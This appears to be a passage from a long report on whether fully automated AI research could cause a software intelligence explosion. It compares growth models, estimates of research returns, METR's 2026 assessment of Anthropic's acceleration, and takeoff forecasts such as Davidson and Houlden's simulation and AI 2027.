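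Suppose instead that labour supplies 55% of research effort and experiment compute the other 45%, and that the two combine in a Cobb-Douglas function (σ = 1). If the company's experiment compute is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 46%. The exponent on labour falls from 0.5 to 0.55 × 0.5, or 0.275, and r falls to about 0.83, so progress now fades.

Third, better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Doubling A then lets the company run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, so research effort doubles and r returns to 1.5. This holds for any σ, because labour and experiments grow at the same rate and neither becomes scarce relative to the other.

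| Assumption | r | Length of tenth doubling | Time for A to rise 1,000-fold | Time for A to rise a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour alone | 1.5 | 11 days | 6 months | 8 months |
| Fixed supply of experiments | 0.83 | 44 days | 12 months | 30 months |
| Experiments get cheaper as A rises | 1.5 | 11 days | 6 months | 8 months |

Even the fading case brings a thousandfold gain in a year. At the recent pace of about sixfold a year, that gain would take almost four years. Eth and Davidson make the same point with an r of 0.7. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and A still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. These results depend heavily on how long the first doubling takes. If full automation shortened it only to three months, everything in the table would take three times as long.

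Hardly anyone believes that labour alone is enough. Chan and colleagues leave experiment compute out of their calculations for simplicity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that this simplification makes growth forecasts too optimistic, but still considers accelerating growth plausible enough to prepare for.

Epoch AI's position is close to the fixed-supply case, or more pessimistic. If σ is below 1, labour's contribution keeps shrinking as the number of researchers grows, and r falls towards zero. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought lean towards thinking that experiments will need less compute over time.

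### Estimates from other industries and from software

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from outside AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over the following four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times, which gives an r of about 5. In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than income per person, which implies an r below 1. So r varies greatly between fields, and it can stay far above 1 even as ideas get much harder to find.

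Eth and Davidson collected estimates for software. For image recognition, researchers at Epoch AI compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers between 2012 and 2022. The computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months, and efficiency grew faster than the number of researchers. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise treating that result with special caution.

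In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. They measured research effort by counting the different authors who had published in each subfield, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. If those fields grew at a different rate from the subfield itself, the estimate of r is wrong.

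| Field | r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | not given | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | not given | Forethought |
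| Algorithms in general | 4 | not given | Forethought |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The range for Ho and Whitfill's third subfield is the widest, from 0.4 to 2.7.

Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out a lot of progress. They estimate that better post-training, better scaffolding and running models faster might double r, and that new capabilities might double it again, which gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because the supply of chips would no longer be growing. Both adjustments are guesses, and the final range allows for progress that fades as well as progress that accelerates rapidly.

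Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's averages to estimate how fast progress might accelerate. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, r is about 1.4. Starting from the recent doubling time of four and a half months, the pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, contrary to the usual assumption that researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5 and the same r, the pace would take more than three and a half years to increase tenfold. During that time, A would have to rise about 15 million-fold, compared with about 360-fold in Chan and colleagues' estimate.

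### Counting computing power as an input

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, so their figures include equipment as well as people. The estimates for image recognition and Ho and Whitfill's three subfields count only people. Experiment compute grew quickly over the same years, so counting only people attributes to researchers progress that came partly from chips.

Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, which makes r 1.07 if efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year. Ho and Whitfill also calculated a broader measure of effort, in which computing power has a weight of two-thirds and grows 3.7-fold a year. On that measure, effort grows almost 3.2-fold a year and r drops to 0.8.

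A second correction applies after full automation. If the supply of experiments is fixed, only labour's third of research effort grows with A, so the relevant r is a third of 0.8, or about 0.27, and progress would fade quickly. If the resources needed for each experiment fall in proportion as A rises, this correction disappears and r stays at 0.8, slightly below 1. Measured this way, the evidence for acceleration is much weaker than estimates that count only people suggest.

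Other errors push the estimates down. Nearly all the estimates measure training efficiency and ignore efficiency gains in running models, which would directly enlarge the automated workforce. A more capable researcher may also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested these growth models on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold when A doubles every month. This could make the estimates too high or too low.

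### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used a related model to ask whether AI was already improving fast enough to sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.7.

They assumed that algorithmic efficiency (A) and research effort had each been tripling every year, so r was 1. From the relationship between the index and training compute, they inferred that each doubling of A adds about 4.5 points. One point therefore takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency and, with r at 1, about 15% more research effort. Progress can keep accelerating on its own only if each new point makes research at least 15% more productive, enough to offset the extra effort the next point requires.

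To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. An average of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain.

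Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the staff's own work. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or an average of 3% a point over 16 points. But they think the gain per point has been rising, so a company could be over the threshold now even if its average was well below it.

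The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast A has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of that growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If effort triples every year in each case, the threshold changes as follows.

| Yearly growth in A | What the estimate covers | r | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
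| 2.5-fold | pretraining, frontier models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | all stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The comparison between 15% and 9% is therefore weak evidence that acceleration hasn't begun, and even weaker evidence about what will happen after full automation.

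Cunningham and colleagues look ahead using older research on the trade-off between training and running models. This research implies that one extra point of capability is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. After full automation, these copies supply all research labour. If labour accounts for 55% of research effort, each point raises effort by 8% to 17%, so only values near the top of the range reach the 15% threshold. As in the three-case example, a fixed supply of experiments could determine whether progress accelerates or fades.

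### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Jones's model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and in October 2026 published a model that separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

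If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for the tasks it already does, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks without gaining any researchers. A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough, and the slower one limits how fast it can go.

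Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and for efficiency it is the 1.07 given above. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which had been doubling every 131 days, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. These figures give an r of 3.45 for capability.

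Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs, and efficiency was the slower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the chosen ranges as much as the evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

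The model never reaches full automation, since some tasks always remain for people. But it suggests that once AI can do every task, the capability condition no longer applies and acceleration depends on efficiency. The estimated r for efficiency is 1.07, which is too close to 1 for the data to show whether progress would accelerate. Tadepalli counts better work on the same task as efficiency, so an automated researcher with superhuman research taste would still help. The model leaves out experiment compute, so both corrections described above apply to the 1.07 estimate.

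### The time between generations

In Jones's model, researchers benefit from an improvement as soon as they find it, but real companies first have to train, test and install each new version. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed for one round of improvement the "generation time" and argues that economists' models have neglected it.

When r is above 1, Jones's equation predicts infinite progress by a definite date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If successive generations take one year, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If no generation can take less than a day, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and progress stays finite however large each improvement is.

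In the three-case example, when r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a month, A reaches infinity after a little over nine months under the smooth equation. If the researchers can use their improvements only at the end of each month, A has risen about 12,000-fold after nine months. It would still pass a 100,000-fold gain in the eleventh month, which meets Davidson's definition of a software intelligence explosion. Ord's argument is therefore a strong objection to forecasts of unlimited progress by a particular date, but a much weaker one to forecasts of very fast progress within a year.

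Ord thinks the generation time will probably stop falling at some point, because every kind of improvement takes some minimum time. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people and rounds got shorter, then settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally slow as AI approached some upper limit.

This also makes an explosion harder to recognise from early data. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would be accelerating, but that pattern can continue indefinitely without capability ever reaching infinity. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and later training on tasks with checkable answers.

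### How far algorithms can improve

Any algorithm needs some computation to train or run a capable model, so A has an upper limit on any fixed set of chips, and r must fall to zero as A approaches that limit.

Human learning is one reason to expect a lot of room below that limit. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 6 × 10²³ in 20 years. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on 5 × 10¹³ tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 500 times as many. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would save almost three orders of magnitude of compute, and nothing suggests that evolution found the best possible learning algorithm. This comparison is rough, because the brain's figure is a guess and the model learns far more facts than any person does.

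Progress could also stop well before any physical limit. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of algorithm that nobody has found. A lack of training data could keep AI from learning certain skills, however efficient its algorithms became. Automated researchers might also get stuck because later systems inherit the weaknesses of the first ones.

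Progress would stop accelerating once r fell below 1, long before A reached its limit. Suppose A can rise by 12 orders of magnitude, as Forethought roughly estimates, and r falls by the same amount with each one, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.5, it reaches 1 after four orders of magnitude, so progress accelerates until A has risen 10,000-fold. If r starts at Tadepalli's 1.07, it reaches 1 when A has risen only about sixfold, which is about as much as A rises in a year at the recent pace.

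## What partial automation has done to the pace of AI progress so far

Leading companies have already automated enough of their research to test some of these ideas against their recent progress. The most detailed look inside one of them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, though it supplied free tokens.

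### METR's estimate of the pace

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also includes scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR compared growth in the index since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
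| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Each doubling of effective compute adds a roughly fixed number of points to an index of this kind, so if the index rises twice as fast, effective compute is doubling twice as often. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year before the pace doubled, it would now be growing a hundredfold a year.

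METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 may be too low. Todd had similarly suggested, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that a jump in Anthropic's scores in spring 2026 might have been the company catching up after lagging on the index.

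The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test those models.

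METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

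The evidence for these last findings is mostly secret. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. The doubling is therefore the best-supported of METR's findings, while readers have to take the 80% and the lack of bottlenecks largely on trust. METR had no obvious wish to find an acceleration and, according to Mowshowitz, hadn't expected a substantial one, which is somewhat reassuring.

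Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction. In April it said AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the August document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document.

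The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when capabilities progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

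### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have increased researchers' output by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more in three steps.

Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency have each been growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so that effective compute grows by 1. For effective compute to grow by 2 a year while training compute still contributes 0.5, algorithmic efficiency has to contribute 1.5, three times its old rate. If algorithmic efficiency had contributed two-thirds of the earlier growth instead of half, its rate would have to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra considers a 2.5- to 3-fold increase reasonable, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

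Cotra estimates the labour needed to improve A that quickly using a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour and experiment compute equal weights, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling that pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, so it needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the extra labour. Cotra guesses that after several months, the uplift needed from AI has reached about tenfold.

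That guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Suppose A used to triple every year and now doubles 2.5 times as often. This requires an initial uplift of 6.25. After three months, A is about 1.5 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If r is 1, research effort must also be 1.5 times as high again to keep up the pace. Because labour has only half the weight, the uplift must rise to about 14, and to about 32 after six months. A figure of ten therefore implies either that returns diminish more slowly than this or that AI's contribution built up gradually. The second is quite likely, since METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

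A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense has the same effect as every researcher doing everything ten times as fast, which speeds up research far more than having ten times the staff. With a parallelization exponent (λ) of 0.4, a company would need more than 300 times as many people to get the same effect by hiring.

### How far to trust what staff report

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their uplift at about 12, close to Cotra's estimate of ten. But Cotra's figure is a round guess from a wide range, so the match is little evidence that either estimate is right.

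Running the calculation forwards gives a slightly better check. In March 2026, the median answer in Anthropic's staff survey was an uplift of four. If the weights are equal throughout and ideas get no harder to find, an uplift of four doubles the pace of software progress and makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. An uplift of 12 makes overall progress 2.2 times as fast. These results are in line with the measured trend, in which Anthropic's estimates rose from at least 1.5 in September to METR's figure of about two.

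The survey answers are still poor evidence. Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that one straightforward meaning of a fourfold gain is that Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI if every employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought a gain that large was very unlikely. People who say "four times" may instead be thinking of the tasks they now hand to agents, many of which they would never have done by hand.

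In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models posed little risk from automated research. METR found the survey provided little evidence for this because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but for other reasons.

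There is no good experiment to check the surveys against. In METR's trial of early 2025, AI slowed developers down by about 20%, but they thought it had sped them up by about 20%. In a later version (METR 2026), more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably gained less from AI than those who refused, so the results understate the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably measure the time spent on each task when developers had several agents working at once. It believes that developers were getting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

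The mistake in the 2025 trial made a slowdown look like a speedup, but it was an overestimate of only about 1.5-fold. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same ratio, their true uplift is eightfold instead of 12-fold. Their error could be much larger, because it is harder to imagine doing the work without AI once agents do most of it.

Code output is a more objective measure, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The timing of the rise may be more useful than its size. Kwa reports that output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. By Kwa's square-root rule, the 2.5-fold rise implies a labour uplift of only 1.6, which would be too little to double the pace of progress. This fits METR's view that something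 else helped in late 2025.

### Tadepalli's case for experiment compute

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute (K) kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this compute probably grew faster, and that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Tadepalli takes the weights from Greenblatt:

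pace of software progress = constant × L^0.55 × K^0.45

The table shows what the formula gives for different combinations, with K measured relative to its old trend.

| Labour uplift | Experiment compute | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | on trend | 1.7 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 times trend | 2.5 |
| 5.3 | on trend | 2.5 |
| 10 | on trend | 3.5 |

A company can therefore reach 2.5 times the old pace with less than half the labour uplift it would otherwise need if its experiment compute grows too. Tadepalli argues that a sensible company would increase its compute. When labour doubles, each extra chip contributes about 1.5 times (2^0.55) as much progress as before, because researchers have more ideas ready to test. Each chip the company buys lowers the value of the next one, which returns to its old level once compute has doubled too. If the price of chips hasn't changed, the company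 should increase compute in proportion to labour.

In that case, labour produces 55% of the speedup and experiment compute 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, dividing METR's 80% in the same way gives 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute, leaving 20% for everything else. Barlark also quotes one of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

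The weak point is the assumption that the price of chips is constant. Anthropic has to get extra chips either from a tight market or from its own training runs and customers, so each additional chip probably costs it more than the last. The more steeply the cost rises, the fewer chips it should add, and the larger AI's share of the combined effect of labour and compute. For AI to account for 80% of that effect, the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of K. AI's share could also be that high if Anthropic was slow to move its chips, but only if it had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company where people constantly argue over who gets computing power.

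METR's confidence about training compute doesn't refute this argument, since a company can run more experiments without training larger models. The lack of an obvious bottleneck doesn't refute it either, since experiment compute may be plentiful over the next year because Anthropic keeps adding to it.

The dispute is partly about which progress to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the progress from those chips wouldn't have happened without AI, and METR could reasonably count it in the 80%. Tadepalli counts only the progress AI would have produced if the number of chips had stayed on its earlier trend. His measure is more useful to a regulator, because it indicates how much a limit on research computing would slow a company down. It is also more relevant to a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens without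 additional chips.

Anthropic's records could show whether its experiment compute grew faster than it used to. If it had been tripling every year, it would have to grow 7.5-fold in a year to end at 2.5 times that trend. Anthropic's spending on all computing has been growing about fourfold a year, which buys about 5.4 times as much computing power if chips also get 1.35 times cheaper. Experiments would then have to take a share of the total about 40% larger than before. That shift is large but not implausible, and a monthly record going back to 2024 would reveal it. If experiment compute grew no faster than before, Tadepalli's explanation fails.

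Such a record would have to separate the computing power used for experiments from the computing power used for final training runs and for running research agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computing power, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A single snapshot can't show whether growth sped up, so the proposal will help answer this question only after several rounds of publication, or if Anthropic adds its earlier figures. Even a full record wouldn't prove that the exponents are right. That would take a randomised trial like the one Cunningham and colleagues propose.

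### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. This earlier speedup came around the time companies began training models to reason at length, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused it. So a new training method can nearly double the pace without help from automated research, and the 2026 acceleration could have a similar cause. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, which means the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier one.

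In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data and scored how well it predicted the later data. On three measures, including the index and METR's time horizons, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. That measure allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained for.

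Several curves that keep getting steeper fit the data nearly as well as the two straight lines. The study therefore doesn't show whether the pace increased once or began to accelerate continuously. It also predates most of the period that METR examined.

Capability scores are also an indirect measure of research. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, measures discoveries directly, using public records up to August. The clearest change is in software security. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026. Microsoft was disclosing vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit rose much less, so many of the additional disclosed vulnerabilities may matter little.

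In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July. Cunningham and Rush also found that AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, which they considered weak evidence of a faster pace.

The evidence closest to AI research concerns algorithms, where a study of seven long-running records found no clear acceleration. The records included the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest in image recognition, commercial optimisation software and the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and was still gaining at that rate. Only one change to it was credited to a language model, and that change made it 0.6% faster. AI agents had contributed five NanoGPT records, but these accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress.

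Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling, because researchers have shown AI beating the best known results on several optimisation problems at trivial cost. One possible explanation is that few people have reason to pay for a faster chess engine, whereas companies have spent heavily on AI searches for security flaws. Another is that a company that finds a better way to train models has a strong reason to keep it secret. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help with building frontier models, so contestants outside the company may not have the tools its staff have.

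Companies have announced modest gains. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, made one important operation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with work that made text generation over 15% more efficient. A thousandfold rise in A would take many improvements of that size. The flat public records are a good reason to doubt that AI has sped up algorithmic research everywhere, but they provide little evidence about a company that has better models and far more computing power and doesn't plan to publish.

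### From partial to full automation

If METR is right about the pace and experiment compute stayed on trend, the lowest proposed ceilings are too low. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the pace of software progress, but Cotra calculates that the pace recently increased by a factor of two to three.

Higher ceilings are much harder to test at today's level of automation. With a labour uplift of ten, software progress would be 2.4 times as fast as before if the ceiling were 5.7, 2.8 times if it were 32, and 3.2 times if there were no ceiling. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress corresponds to 1.6 to 5 for software, so it fits all three cases. If Tadepalli is right, we can learn even less about σ from the recent data, because when labour and experiment compute both grow 2.5-fold, the formula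 gives progress 2.5 times as fast whatever σ is.

Today's pace also reflects a limit that full automation would remove. People still choose most research directions, and a tenfold labour uplift may be the most they can manage while still doing a tenth of the work themselves. In that case, a company's gains could level off just before full automation and then rise sharply. On the other hand, some of the recent speedup may have been a one-time gain from clearing a backlog of experiments that were waiting for someone to write the code.

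No company has yet had to rely on faster researchers without also adding chips. Over the past year, Anthropic could give its faster researchers more computing power. But if full automation multiplied its labour by a thousand, it couldn't multiply its experiments by a thousand too. Tadepalli's exponents imply that software progress would then be about 45 times as fast if K stayed on trend, or 73 times as fast if the company found three times as many chips for experiments. Both figures assume that σ would still be 1 when the ratio of labour to chips was a hundred times higher than any in METR's data.

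## Forecasts of the pace after full automation

If software progress became 45 times as fast on the day AI took over all research, it might keep accelerating for a year or slow down within weeks. To estimate how much AI would improve in that year, a forecaster has to combine the initial speedup with how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much software can improve in total.

### Davidson and Houlden's four inputs

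*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a simple simulation to forecast the pace of progress after full automation. The simulation uses the scenario from Forethought's interviews, in which 30 fast-thinking copies replace each researcher, but keeps the supply of chips fixed. The simulated company never pauses to check that its systems are safe or to assess legal risks.

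They count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. By that measure, they estimate software had been doubling every three months. They assume software had produced half of recent AI progress and chips the other half, so a year of ordinary progress equals eight doublings of software. Making three years of progress in one year would take 24 doublings, or one every 15 days, and would raise effective compute about 1,000-fold.

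The first input is the initial speed-up, measured against the pace of software progress in 2020–2024. Forethought's interviews with five researchers imply a factor of about 10 if we use their direct answers, and 28 if we combine their answers about separate improvements. A Cobb-Douglas formula gives 15, by multiplying a factor of 5.5 from faster thinking by 2.8 from having more researchers. AI 2027 gives 5 for a roughly similar system. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than most of these, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

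The second input is the returns to research (r). They start from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and raise it to 4, because better software also makes researchers more capable and because the estimate leaves out post-training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer develop methods for ever larger computers, and to 1.2 because the easier improvements would be gone by about 2030. The corrections nearly cancel out, but several are guesses, and changing any one of those guesses could move r below 1.

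The third input is the room left for improvement. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10²⁸ operations, 10,000 times their estimate for a human brain over a lifetime of learning. They then guess how much better than the brain a learning algorithm could be with better data and none of the brain's physical constraints. Combined with the 10,000-fold gap, this leaves room for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

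The last input is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. The median is 0.3, the product of a parallelization exponent (λ) of 0.6 and a weight of one-half on labour.

### What the simulation gives

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with random values from these ranges. In 57% of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years of progress did. In 41% of runs, three years of progress happened within four months. They advise taking only the first digit of these numbers seriously.

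With every input at its median, their equations give a little over four years of progress in the first year. Progress accelerates until effective compute has risen about 70-fold. At that point r drops below 1 and progress slows. The next table shows the effect of moving one input at a time to the end of its range while the others stay at their medians.

| Input | Low | Median | High | Years of progress in first year, low input | Years of progress in first year, high input |
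|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Doublings of pace per doubling of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |

The returns to research, r, affect the result most. If r starts at 0.4, even an eightfold jump in pace fades so fast that the company makes only about one year's worth of progress in that year. If r starts at 3.6, the company uses up all the available room for progress. The amount of room matters more than r for the chance of ten years' progress, because in about 40% of the runs fewer than ten years of progress remain.

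The fastest runs are hard to believe because no company could test and install new versions quickly enough. When r starts at 3.6, software doubles every 20 minutes at the peak. Ord's argument about generation time therefore weakens the 18% estimate much more than the 57% estimate. However, Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which training has to get faster along with research, and the results hardly changed.

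The model also sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1, so a shortage of chips never caps the pace. If σ were as low as Epoch AI's estimate from manufacturing, the pace would be capped at 5.7 and the median jump of 8 would be impossible. A company that ran at the cap all year would make just under three years of overall progress, so the 57% would fall to almost nothing. The headline result would therefore not hold, whatever the value of r.

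Part of the initial speed-up may already have happened since 2025. If software progress at Anthropic is already two to three times as fast as it was, as Cotra calculates, reaching a factor of 8 would take only another three- or fourfold increase. Davidson and Houlden's "gradual boost" version, which allows for such a build-up, gives a 59% chance of three years' progress in one year and a 32% chance of ten years' progress. The chance of ten years' progress is higher in this version mainly because it starts earlier, when r is higher and there is more room for improvement.

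### AI 2027's speed-ups

*AI 2027* predicted a faster takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it). *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides that period into gaps between four milestones. For each gap, it estimates how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI's help or more training compute, then divides that time by the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress.

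| Milestone | Speed-up | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

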